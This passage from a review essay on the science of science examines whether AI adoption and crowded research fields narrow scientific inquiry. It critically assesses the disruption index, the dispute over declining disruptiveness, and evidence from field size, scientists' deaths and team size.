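Papers that build on the same AI research also seem to engage less with one another. When several papers cite the same AI paper, they cite one another 22% less often than papers that share a non-AI source. Individual scientists still have a strong incentive to use AI, since those who do publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for the narrower focus and found that the availability of data fits best. AI is most useful in areas with plenty of data, so research that uses it concentrates there.

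The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers from the same science, not science before and after AI, although Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so they can't have shrunk science as a whole by anything close to 4.63%. Some of the gap may also arise because papers that describe neural networks resemble one another whatever their topic. One result suggests broadening instead: the papers that cite a given AI paper cover 3.46% more ground, on average, than those that cite a non-AI paper.

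Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics to separate the use of AI from its development. They say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Many of the AI papers used older techniques for sorting and simplifying data. These techniques analyse measurements that a scientist has already chosen to collect, whereas scientists can use a language model to help choose what to study.

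Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to study AI tools that give advice. In their main setting, 100 teams search for the best approach to a problem, such as developing a drug. An approach consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on nine of the others. In each round, a team may copy a more successful team, try changing one of the ten decisions it has the expertise to judge, or ask an AI tool. The tool advises only on the ten computational decisions. In the basic version, it tells every team to copy the computational decisions of the team currently doing best.

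Such advice can fail because it ignores the rest of a team's work. Suppose the leading team predicts patients' reactions with a method that needs detailed hospital records. Advice to use that method is useless to a team working with village clinics that lack such records. In the model, teams reject changes that don't improve their results, so the bad advice does no direct harm, but it uses up a round that the team could have spent trying something new.

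Uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average, measured by how many decisions any two teams made differently over the course of the search. Despite this loss, communities that used the tool moderately ended up with better approaches than those without it when at least 80% of the connections between decisions stayed within the computational half or within the other half. At 70% or less, the tool made little difference at best, and heavy use made things worse. Communities whose teams could judge 15 of the 20 decisions often did better early on with the tool but finished behind those without it. They made much the same mistake as Zollman's scientists, who shared every result and settled too soon.

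The researchers tried two remedies. In one, the tool recommended the decisions of a team drawn at random from the top tenth, which helped only when the problem split neatly in two. In the other, the tool found the single change that would most help the team asking, given its other decisions. This improved results under a much wider range of conditions, and with light use it kept variety as high as in communities without AI, or slightly higher. The gains were larger when teams spent their own effort on the decisions the tool couldn't advise on. Fazelpour and colleagues describe the personalised tool as highly idealised, since it has exact information about how much each change would help each team, although a version that sometimes made errors gave a similar pattern.

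Machine learning looks more like the tangled problem than the neat one, because a new network design often works only with the right data, training settings and chips. Advice that ignores a team's circumstances may therefore mislead it. Many researchers also consult the same few language models. On this account, the field is exposed to the harmful kind of convergence unless those models take account of each project.

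The evidence so far gives little support to the worry that language models are narrowing research. Computer science took up these models early, and Bekkerman and colleagues found that the words the models tend to favour, such as "underscore", spread furthest in that field. Yet computer science papers converged more slowly after 2022 than before. When Bekkerman and colleagues tested whether convergence had sped up or its trend had stayed the same, the data favoured no change by 3.4 to 1, or by 2.4 to 1 without the figures for 2025. However, three years is a short time, and papers that appeared in 2023 often came from ideas people had before they used these tools.

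Fazelpour and colleagues note that some advocates expect AI to widen the search by finding promising directions that people have neglected. AI may also do so by making research labour cheap. In the example in which approach B yields nothing until 25 people work on it, everyone stays with A. If AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do the work of the other 24, one person willing to try B is enough to start.

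Having more workers also helps. If the field in that example had 1,000 credit-seeking workers instead of 100, and B needed no minimum staff, about 250 would choose B. The chance that at least one approach works would then be 0.68, the highest possible with A and B, compared with 0.635 for 100 credit-seekers. Diffusion models may be a real example of this benefit, since patient, cheap workers trying one variant after another might have found the necessary practical adjustments sooner.

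The argument holds only if neglected ideas lack labour. Spiking networks have lacked suitable chips, and better code from AI agents doesn't change that. A new language model design may need an expensive training run to show whether it works, and a company will weigh that run against another one for the design it already trusts. Copies of one AI system may also favour the same long shots, in which case 250 of them would add less variety than 250 people. Cheap AI labour is therefore most likely to help neglected ideas that researchers can test on a small scale.

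## How breakthroughs are measured, and whether they have become rarer

To show that narrower research leads to fewer breakthroughs in a field, researchers have to count them. Most recent attempts use the disruption index, a score calculated from citations. Its best-known result is that science and technology have become steadily less disruptive since the Second World War. The journal that published this result, *Nature*, ran a critique in August 2026 that attributed much of the decline to faulty records, along with a reply from the original researchers.

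### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the index for patents in 2017, and Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers two years later. They reasoned that when a work really changes a field, the people who use it stop citing what came before. To score a paper, as Bornmann, Ettl and Leibel (2024), in *In search of innovative potential*, explain, one sorts later papers by what they cite:

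- NF is the number that cite the paper but nothing on its reference list.
- NB is the number that cite both the paper and at least one work on its reference list.
- NR is the number that cite at least one work on the reference list but not the paper.

The index is then

DI = (NF − NB) / (NF + NB + NR).

The disruption index runs from −1, when every later paper that cites a paper or its sources cites both, to 1, when all of them cite the paper but not its sources. Suppose 60 later papers cite a new method alone, 20 cite it together with one of its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. The score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40. If many newcomers then work on the older approach, and the number of papers citing only the sources grows to 400, the score drops to 40/480 = 0.08, although the same 80 papers use the new method. The drop is defensible if the index is meant to measure how much of a field a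 paper moved, since a method that most of the field ignores has displaced little, but that is different from measuring how new the paper's idea was.

Growth also makes conservative papers look less conservative. If 20 papers cite the method alone and 60 cite it with its sources, the score rises from −0.40 to −0.08 as the number of papers citing only the sources (NR) grows from 20 to 400.

Most papers score close to 0 on the disruption index. Bornmann, Ettl and Leibel scored 8,560 papers that appeared in *Nature* and *Science* between 2016 and 2020, and only four reached 0.3. The highest score, 0.5, went to a report on a bacterium that digests PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. Yet Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that an obscure paper can reach 0.33 with only three later papers, if two cite it without citing any of its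 references and the third cites both it and one of its references. Careful analysts therefore score only papers with some minimum number of citations and references.

One variant, DI5, deals with habitual citation. Researchers often cite a famous older work out of politeness or routine, and a single such citation moves a later paper from NF to NB. DI5 counts a paper in NB only if it cites at least five of the works on the reference list. If only five of the 20 papers in the example do so, the score becomes (60 − 5)/(60 + 5 + 20) = 0.65. (The similar label CD5 means something else: the ordinary index, calculated from citations in the first five years after publication.)

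### Longer reference lists

Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, and more papers come out each year. Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this growth pushes scores down even if science itself hasn't changed. Suppose a later paper that cites a work has a 5% chance of also citing each item on that work's reference list. If the list has 10 items, 60% of those later papers cite none of them, but if it has 30, only 21% do. Out of 100 later papers, the number citing none of the references (NF) falls from 60 to 21, and the number citing at least one (NB) rises from 40 to 79. Even if NR is zero, the score falls from 0.20 to −0.58.

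Whether to correct for longer reference lists by comparing only papers with lists of equal length depends on why the lists got longer. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes this problem in comparisons of research teams, where large teams score lower than small ones. Large teams may cite more because their projects build on more earlier work, in which case adjusting for list length would hide a real difference between large and small teams. If the extra references are only habit, failing to adjust creates a false difference. The same problem arises when comparing papers from 1950 with papers from 2010.

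Huang and Xie proposed another solution, 1D, which calculates the index separately for each reference and averages the results. Lin, Yang and Wu objected that 1D rises as the reference list gets longer, whereas the original index falls. 1D also gives every reference equal weight, so a dozen obscure ones can count for more than the two works a paper actually builds on.

### Unusual combinations and prize lists

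Another approach measures where an idea came from instead of what it replaced. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues listed every pair of journals in each paper's references and compared how often the pair occurs in the literature with how often it occurs when citations are shuffled at random between papers. If a pair occurs 40 times, and the shuffled versions average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the pair's score is (40 − 60)/10 = −2, which marks it as unusual. Across 17.9 million papers, those that combined very conventional pairs with a few unusual ones were twice as likely as others to become highly cited.

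That result is consistent with both views of concentration, because the unusual pairs suggest recombination and the conventional majority of pairs suggests Kuhn's shared tradition. However, highly cited papers are not necessarily breakthroughs.

Measuring novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals doesn't require waiting for later citations. The 2015 paper on diffusion models, which drew on physics, might have stood out on the day it appeared. But many unusual combinations produce nothing useful, and the measure can't distinguish them from the ones that do. It also compares journals rather than ideas, and machine learning papers mostly cite a few large conferences and one preprint archive, so a combination of two distant ideas could easily look like an ordinary pair of venues.

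Novelty and disruption are separate properties. *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts* (Li, Livan and Righi, 2024) summarises a study by Erin Leahey and colleagues of how they relate. The study sorted novel contributions into new methods, new theories and new results. New methods tended to be more disruptive and new theories less disruptive, while new results had no reliable effect. If this holds in machine learning, where a typical paper proposes a method, the field may score high on disruption regardless of how conceptual its advances are.

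Expert judgement is the most direct evidence. Analysts can use lists of prizewinning papers, or ask researchers which papers changed their field. But prizes often come decades late, and a committee that gives one award a year will do so however good that year's science was. So prize lists can't show that breakthroughs have become rarer, though they can help to check an index.

### The dispute over a decline

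Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used data on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to calculate the index for papers from 1945 to 2010 and patents from 1976 to 2010, counting citations over five years. Average scores fell for both, in every broad field. The range of words in titles and abstracts also narrowed, which they took as a sign of decline that doesn't depend on citations. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly level, so the average fell mostly because the number of less disruptive works grew.

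Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that the charts of the score distribution left out every paper and patent with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped the last bar, which contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents. The averages still included them.

Most of these works scored 1 because the database listed no references for them. Later papers therefore had no sources to cite, so NB and NR are both zero and the index becomes NF/NF, which equals 1 after a single citation. About 4.3% of the papers in the 2023 study scored 1. If all the others had scored 0, that 4.3% alone would have produced an average of 0.043. The average paper scores about 0.040, according to the original researchers, so a small group of odd records can account for a trend.

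Holst and colleagues then checked whether the records were accurate. Web of Science, the database behind the 2023 results for papers, is not open to everyone, so they mainly used SciSciNet, a free alternative with 39.9 million papers. They opened the originals of 100 random papers and 100 random patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Records with a score of 1 and no references also make up a smaller share of recent work than of older work, probably because databases have improved. On this account, the falling line on the chart reflects better record-keeping.

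To test the account, they first removed every work with a score of 1. The decline then almost vanished for papers, in both Web of Science and SciSciNet, and shrank substantially for patents. They also added a term for missing references to the regression that the 2023 study had used to adjust for changing citation habits. In SciSciNet, the drop in the average paper's score between 1944 and 2011 shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. For patents, the drop between 1980 and 2010 shrank from 0.37 to 0.16. Finally, they examined citation networks in which an algorithm had reassigned citations at random. The average score fell in those too, even though random citations can't reflect a change in how scientists think.

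Holst and colleagues also found no decline in computer science when they excluded papers that scored exactly 1. In a database of 1.68 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010, 182,398 (about 11%) had that score, and 85% of those had no recorded references.

The original researchers replied in a preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). They ran the critics' regression, which includes a term for missing references, on their own data. The average paper's score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and the average patent's by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. They compare the drop for papers to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also point out that the critics' own table shows a statistically significant decline, which the critics did not discuss.

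They then criticized SciSciNet, where 23.1% of works score 1, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science. When they matched the critics' sample to another database, about 20% turned out not to be research, including at least 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries and similar items, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss. Such items by nature have no references, and their share fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Web of Science contained 48 of the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand, and it properly recorded the references for 45 of those 48.

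They also defended including some works without references, because a paper that opens a subject may have nothing to cite. Their examples include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement and Dennis Gabor's paper on holography. Such papers exist, but there can't be anywhere near 972,161 of them.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's new title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", is more modest than the preprint's, which called the artefacts "the hidden drivers". Vincent Ginis, who led the research, makes a stronger claim in a press release from Vrije Universiteit Brussel. He says that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the errors are corrected, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Michael Park works,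 reports the same main finding as the reply's preprint, a large and statistically significant decline.

For patents, both sides find a drop of about 0.16 after the correction, less than half the uncorrected 0.37. For papers, the drops of 0.04 in SciSciNet and 0.082 in Web of Science are both well above zero but small on a scale that spans 2 points. Statistical significance doesn't help much here, because with tens of millions of papers almost any difference is significant. The remaining dispute is largely over what counts as a large drop. Most papers score very close to 0, so a change of 0.082 would lift a median paper to the 93rd percentile, and the same decline looks small in raw scores but large in rankings.

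Park and colleagues' criticism of SciSciNet is convincing and undermines the manual check of papers, but it is less convincing as a defence of the original curve. Removing the scores of 1 flattened the line for papers in Web of Science too, though this test is crude because it also removes papers that earned a score of 1. Even if editorials rather than lost references caused the trend in SciSciNet, that trend didn't reflect a change in the nature of research. The manual check of patents used the same patent database as the 2023 study, so the criticism of SciSciNet doesn't apply to it.

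The two sides also disagree about the randomised networks. Park and colleagues argue that shuffling leaves NR largely unchanged, so the average score in a shuffled network should follow the real one. They prefer to drop NR from the formula, after which the score declines in the real network and stays flat in the shuffled one. But the shuffled score stays flat at about 1, the maximum, because papers that cite a given paper in a shuffled network almost never also cite its sources. The comparison therefore can't reveal a bias that lowers scores. This version of the index is also just as sensitive to longer reference lists, as the example with 10 and 30 items shows.

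The critics have shown that missing references caused more than half of the measured drop in patents and probably much of the drop in papers, but the original researchers have shown that some decline remains. Neither group has shown how much of the remaining decline is due to longer reference lists. The regression both groups use adjusts for list length, but it assumes that going from 5 to 10 references has the same effect as going from 55 to 60. Holst and colleagues mention a better adjustment but did not make it.

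### Other evidence of decline

Funk and others have since listed 105 studies on the question in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and most report a decline. The count overstates the independent evidence. About twenty of the studies use one database, Microsoft Academic Graph, from which SciSciNet is derived, so they may share its faults. The list even includes the critique by Holst and colleagues, because its table shows a significant decline, and an earlier study by Petersen and colleagues that attributes the decline to citation inflation.

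Studies that don't rely on citations are more useful. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Another text-based measure of patents rose and fell with the economy instead of declining steadily. Other studies cover car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, so they provide little evidence on whether new scientific ideas are becoming rarer.

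The 2023 data lacked references to patents from before 1976, which Macher and colleagues added. In Wu and colleagues' summary, the decline then became more modest, and the number of highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, especially in information technology. Petersen and colleagues say the same study shows a rising rate of disruption in several fields central to computing. In later work, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026), they argue that disruptiveness in science may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues object that the later study starts after the steepest part of the fall and leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which could exclude some of the most disruptive work.

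Economic evidence also points to a slowdown. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that many industries need ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But a field could need more research for each improvement and still have as many new ideas as before.

The results for AI conflict. Xuli Tang and colleagues scored 646,100 AI papers and found that average disruptiveness, measured as a percentile, fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose as deep learning spread. Another study found a decline across 665,000 AI papers, using their content instead of their citations to measure disruption. AI patents also became less disruptive over the past two decades. Scores would rise as they did after 2014 if researchers dropped older methods and stopped citing them. In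 that case, a few breakthroughs around 2012 could have raised the scores of thousands of later papers that merely applied them, and the average would reflect how quickly researchers changed what they cited rather than how many new ideas they had.

### Whether the index finds breakthroughs

A measure of breakthroughs should at least give high scores to famous ones. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues report in a 2026 paper, discussed below, that some studies find Nobel papers highly disruptive, while others find them no more disruptive than a typical comparison paper.

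*Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tests eight versions of the disruption index on 10.7 million papers from 1990 to 2020. For each version, it estimates the probability that a random paper honoured by a prize or a journal scores higher than a random paper without such an honour. A measure no better than chance would get 0.5.

| Honoured papers | Number | Original index | DI5 | Citation count |
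|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computing) | 35 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Nobel Prize | 63 | 0.53 | 0.87 | over 0.99 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 196 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 51 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 247 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The original index does no better than chance for Nobel papers, and much worse for medical prizes and *Science*'s annual breakthroughs. Nobel papers do have a higher average score, but a few very high scores can raise an average while the typical prizewinner ranks in the middle. Important papers often score low because many of the thousands of people who cite them also cite the earlier work. DI5 does much better than the original index, but simple citation counts beat every version of the index in every row.

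The comparison is biased toward citation counts, since prize committees tend to notice work that is already famous, and a prize brings more citations. It is harder for an index to add anything to citation counts, and for most prizes none did. The exception was the Turing Award, where combining the original index with citation counts raised the result from 0.83 to 0.85. The Turing Award is the prize closest to machine learning, but the gain is based on only 35 papers.

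Under two of the newer versions, 1D and one that divides NR by the number of references, review articles score as more disruptive than original research, although reviews mainly summarise others' work. Scores on the original index also tend to rise as citations accumulate. For more than 60% of papers, the score was higher ten years after publication than after five.

Li, Livan and Righi studied how disruption relates to citations in 898,624 computer science papers and 1.24 million physics papers from 1986 to 2015. In computer science, the most disruptive papers received far more citations than average, but the most-cited papers were not especially disruptive, and over the whole set the correlation between the two was −0.26. The two measures would therefore give quite different lists of computer science breakthroughs. Among the top 30% of computer science papers by citations, disruption tended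 to rise with citations for papers from 1986 to 1995, but to fall with citations for papers from later decades.

Comparisons between countries suggest that the index can be high for reasons unrelated to breakthroughs. Larrègue and Gingras reanalysed data from a 2026 study in *Science*, which had concluded that older scientists do less disruptive work. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers. China ranked 66th, at 26.9%. The ten highest-ranked countries averaged 1,836 papers each, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems have different citation habits, or replace widely shared references with local ones. Poor database coverage could also contribute, since Bornmann, Ettl and Leibel report that unrecorded references raise scores.

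Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026) published a plan for a better test in October, before collecting any answers, in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*. They will write to about 18,000 immunologists who have each published at least 30 papers. The immunologists will read a short account of a revolution in chemistry, the discovery that an element's atomic number defines it. They will then name a revolutionary discovery in immunology, cite the papers behind it and answer seven questions about it on a ten-point scale. The researchers will check whether those papers score higher on the disruption index and on DI5 than immunology papers in general. They expect a response rate of 2.8%, or about 500 answers.

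The plan leaves out papers on laboratory methods used in many fields, because these tended to dominate in an earlier study. The extreme case is a 1951 paper on measuring protein, with over 355,000 citations. Leaving them out is reasonable for immunology, but many of the most important machine learning papers describe methods, so even a good result would not carry over easily to that field.

### The index and machine learning

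The first difficulty is timing. The usual five-year window for the 2015 diffusion paper would have closed in 2020, the year Ho and colleagues made the method work, so the index would have missed nearly all of the paper's influence. A longer window includes more of the influence of papers that take off late, but it also delays the score. Even a five-year score for a 2024 paper won't be available until 2029, when the field may have changed methods again, which is too late for forecasters to use it as a warning.

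Machine learning research also appears largely in conference papers and preprints, which databases record less reliably than journal articles. If a paper lists 10 references but the database links only three, then with the same 5% chance as before, the share of its citing papers that appear to cite none of its references rises from 60% to 86%. Its score, with NR at zero, rises from 0.20 to 0.72. If coverage of preprints improves, scores will fall without any change in the research. The high share of perfect scores in the computer science database suggests that the problem is serious.

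Advances that come from scale are likely to score low, however large they are. A later paper that discusses GPT-3 has good reason to cite GPT-2 or the original transformer paper as well. Each paper that does so adds to NB and makes GPT-3 look like a refinement. In one sense it was, but it was also a jump in capability, and anyone studying such jumps needs a measure that detects them.

A paper's score can also fall close to zero because it cites a dominant paper. A paper that proposes a real alternative to transformers, for example, would naturally cite the transformer paper. Suppose that 60 later papers cite only the alternative and 20 cite both, as in the first example, while 40,000 cite only the transformer paper. The score is then 40/40,080, or about 0.001. It would be 0.40 if only 20 papers cited the transformer paper alone. DI5 doesn't fix this, because it changes only NB.

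In a field where citations concentrate on a few works, nearly every new paper gets a disruption score close to 0, whatever it contains. When a study such as Chu and Evans's finds little disruption in a crowded field, the low scores may partly reflect the crowding itself.

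## Whether concentrated fields produce fewer breakthroughs

The best-known evidence that crowding holds back new ideas comes from Chu and Evans, who analysed 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations across the 241 subjects in the Web of Science database. Within each subject, they compared years with few papers to years with many. They therefore tested the effect of a field's size rather than its concentration, since a large field can be narrow or broad.

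### Large fields and their most-cited papers

Chu and Evans expected large fields to hinder new ideas in two ways. First, readers who can't keep up with new papers judge each one by its relation to famous work they already know, so authors tie their papers to that work and avoid ideas that are hard to place. Second, when new ideas arrive too quickly, they interfere with one another and none spreads far. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where one grain dropped on a settled pile can start an avalanche across all of it, but sand poured quickly causes small slides that disrupt one another.

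According to the sandpile argument, a field produces fewer breakthroughs when too many new ideas compete at once, which is in tension with the case for diversity. Chu and Evans want journals and reward systems that would help a field focus on promising new work.

Chu and Evans (2021) derived six predictions about how fields change as they grow, and found support for all of them. One was that famous papers would take a larger share of new citations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. Across the largest subjects, the Gini coefficient of citations is around 0.5, about as unequal as incomes in the most unequal countries.

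They also predicted that the list of most-cited papers would change less from year to year in larger subjects. The predicted correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years is 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the top 1% of papers on average receive as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside that group receive about 17% fewer.

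It should then be harder for new papers to join the list, and those that do should get there quickly. Both predictions held. A successful paper from 1980 typically took nine years to reach the top 0.1% of a subject with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a subject with 100,000. Chu and Evans conclude that researchers in big fields no longer discover work gradually, by following references from paper to paper.

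The last two predictions are that large fields have a smaller share of papers with a disruption index above 0 and a smaller share of highly disruptive papers, meaning those in the top 5% of all papers. The paper counts in this table are these shares multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers a year | Share scoring above 0 | Number | Share highly disruptive | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
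| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Even if the index measures breakthroughs perfectly, large fields don't produce fewer of them. A field with a hundred times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. Each paper is much less likely to be highly disruptive, which matters to anyone funding research, but people usually cite the study as evidence that large fields produce fewer breakthroughs in total.

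### Size, age and narrowness

Fields grow as they age, so the effects of size and age are hard to separate. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't directly rule out another explanation, that a young field may explore until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which may then support its growth. In that case, good famous papers would cause the field's growth, much as a breakthrough can cause the concentration that follows it.

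After controlling for calendar year and lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold rise in papers raises the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold rise would add 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the raw comparison, where the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.74. Field size therefore accounts for little more than a third of the raw increase. Another result makes this smaller effect more credible. When a field is ten times larger, the same author's citations are about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% of papers, so crowding seems to change what people cite within their own careers.

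The two results on disruption are weaker, because Chu and Evans took their scores from an earlier study and the index has known faults. Crowding alone pulls scores towards 0, which could shrink the highly disruptive group, but it can't turn a positive score negative, so the fall from 49% to 13% must have another cause. Longer reference lists may be one. Huang and Xie (2026) found in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the average score changes from positive to negative at around 11 references.

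A field can also progress while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. Chu and Evans mention that one article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. It describes a way to measure protein, and the field has advanced since then. *It's all too much* (*Physics Today*, 2021) considered whether such method papers might explain the whole pattern, since a method has more users when there are more scientists, but rejected the idea for physics. The most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods, and one of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. The explanation is harder to dismiss in machine learning, where most of the famous papers describe methods.

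The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds it plausible that progress slows in large fields, but makes an exception for tools that a single laboratory can check, such as CRISPR gene editing and deep learning. These can still spread quickly because anyone who tries them sees that they work. If so, the machine learning ideas most at risk are those that are hard to check.

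The larger limitation is that the study doesn't measure topics. For each subject, it records the number of papers and how citations are distributed among them, but not how many research directions the papers cover. It supports the view that a large number of papers makes new work hard to notice. Whether a narrow field produces fewer breakthroughs than a broad field of the same size remains open.

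### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how fields centered on one person change after that person dies. It uses the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003, all still active in research. This design is stronger than a plain correlation because a death is seldom related to how a subfield's research is going.

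They built small subfields from the star scientists' recent papers. For each paper, an algorithm found others with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords, without using citations. This gave 3,076 subfields whose star had died, each typically containing about 60 papers by the time of the death. They compared these with 31,142 matched subfields whose stars were of similar age and standing but still alive. The two groups had followed similar paths until the deaths.

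Afterwards, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which made up for the loss within five years. Most of the growth came from scientists who had hardly worked in the subfield before. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

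The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on different sources. Almost all the growth came from papers that cited nothing from the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign in the disruption index that these papers overturned earlier work. They describe many small revolutions, in which new ideas emerge without necessarily displacing the old ones.

In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that award federal health grants, and another three edited journals, so few could have used such positions to block rivals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with about 4% after the death of a less cited star.

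The result most relevant to concentration comes from comparing the subfields of the more eminent stars. After a star's death, outsiders' output rose by 22% in subfields whose papers were less alike and by 7% in those focused closely on one subject. Two other measures of how closed a subfield was showed gaps in the same direction, 17% against 10% and 14% against 7%. Azoulay and colleagues call this evidence tentative because the differences are not statistically significant and a subfield's coherence, unlike a star's death, isn't random.

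This is good evidence that a dominant incumbent can keep useful outsiders away. However, it concerns a dominant person in a subfield of perhaps a hundred papers, which differs from a dominant method. Nobody can remove the transformer from machine learning to see whether outsiders would enter. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences organised differently from the life sciences.

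### Small teams, unusual combinations and a disputed index

People arguing for research diversity often cite evidence about team size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects by team size. The version published in *Nature* in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million. As teams grew from one person to fifty, measured disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption.

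Some of this effect reflects the kinds of work that small teams do, so Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same author and adjusted for subject. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. They also found that small teams build on older and less popular work, which would help keep neglected ideas in use. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. Computing was among the consistent exceptions, but the data covered only journals, and most important work in computing appears at conferences.

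In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans concludes that funders should support "a greater diversity of approaches". That goes beyond the data, because the study compares small teams with large ones and doesn't directly measure how a field divides its work among topics. A thousand small teams could all work on language models. Small teams with government funding were also no more disruptive than large ones, so funding more small teams might not lead to much more disruptive work.

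Huang and Xie argue instead that larger teams produce more disruptive papers. To remove the effect of larger teams having longer reference lists, they randomly deleted references from those teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. It also rose when measured with 1D, their own version of the index, in four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

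Their correction is also biased. Deleting references removes some of a large team's real sources, so later papers that cite those sources are counted as if they didn't. Missing database records inflate scores in the same way. Huang and Xie concede that their deletion test can't isolate a cause. And if 1D tends to rise with the length of the reference list, as its critics say, it favours the teams that cite most. The direction of the team-size effect depends on the choice of index, so it is weak evidence for claims about concentration.

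The same difficulty affects evidence on recombination, the argument that new ideas come from unusual combinations of old ones. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) covers 41 million papers and finds that those spanning a wider range of knowledge tend to be less disruptive. It also follows 3,382 papers from preprint to published version and finds that those whose combinations became more unusual tended to become less disruptive. Revision often adds references, which could produce the second result mechanically. Taken at face value, the results suggest that combining ideas is different from replacing them, so a varied field might produce many clever combinations without ever displacing its dominant method.

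### Cautious choices and shared results

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), treated biomedical knowledge as a network that scientists uncover one experiment at a time. They inferred from millions of articles published over 30 years which experiments scientists choose, and compared that strategy with more efficient ones. Scientists mostly study the surroundings of molecules already known to be important. This caution probably helps careers but slows collective discovery, especially in mature fields, where Rzhetsky and colleagues recommend more risk and less repetition.

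A hypothetical example shows why a field's maturity matters. Suppose scientists can test 20 possible links near a famous molecule, each with a 40% chance of being real, or 100 obscure links, each with a 20% chance. They choose at random within a group and don't know what others have tested. After 20 experiments, the famous group yields about 5 real links and the obscure group between 3 and 4, so the cautious choice is better. After 100 experiments, almost all the links in the famous group have been tested, most of them several times, and about 8 have proved real. The same number of experiments on the obscure group would have found nearly 13.

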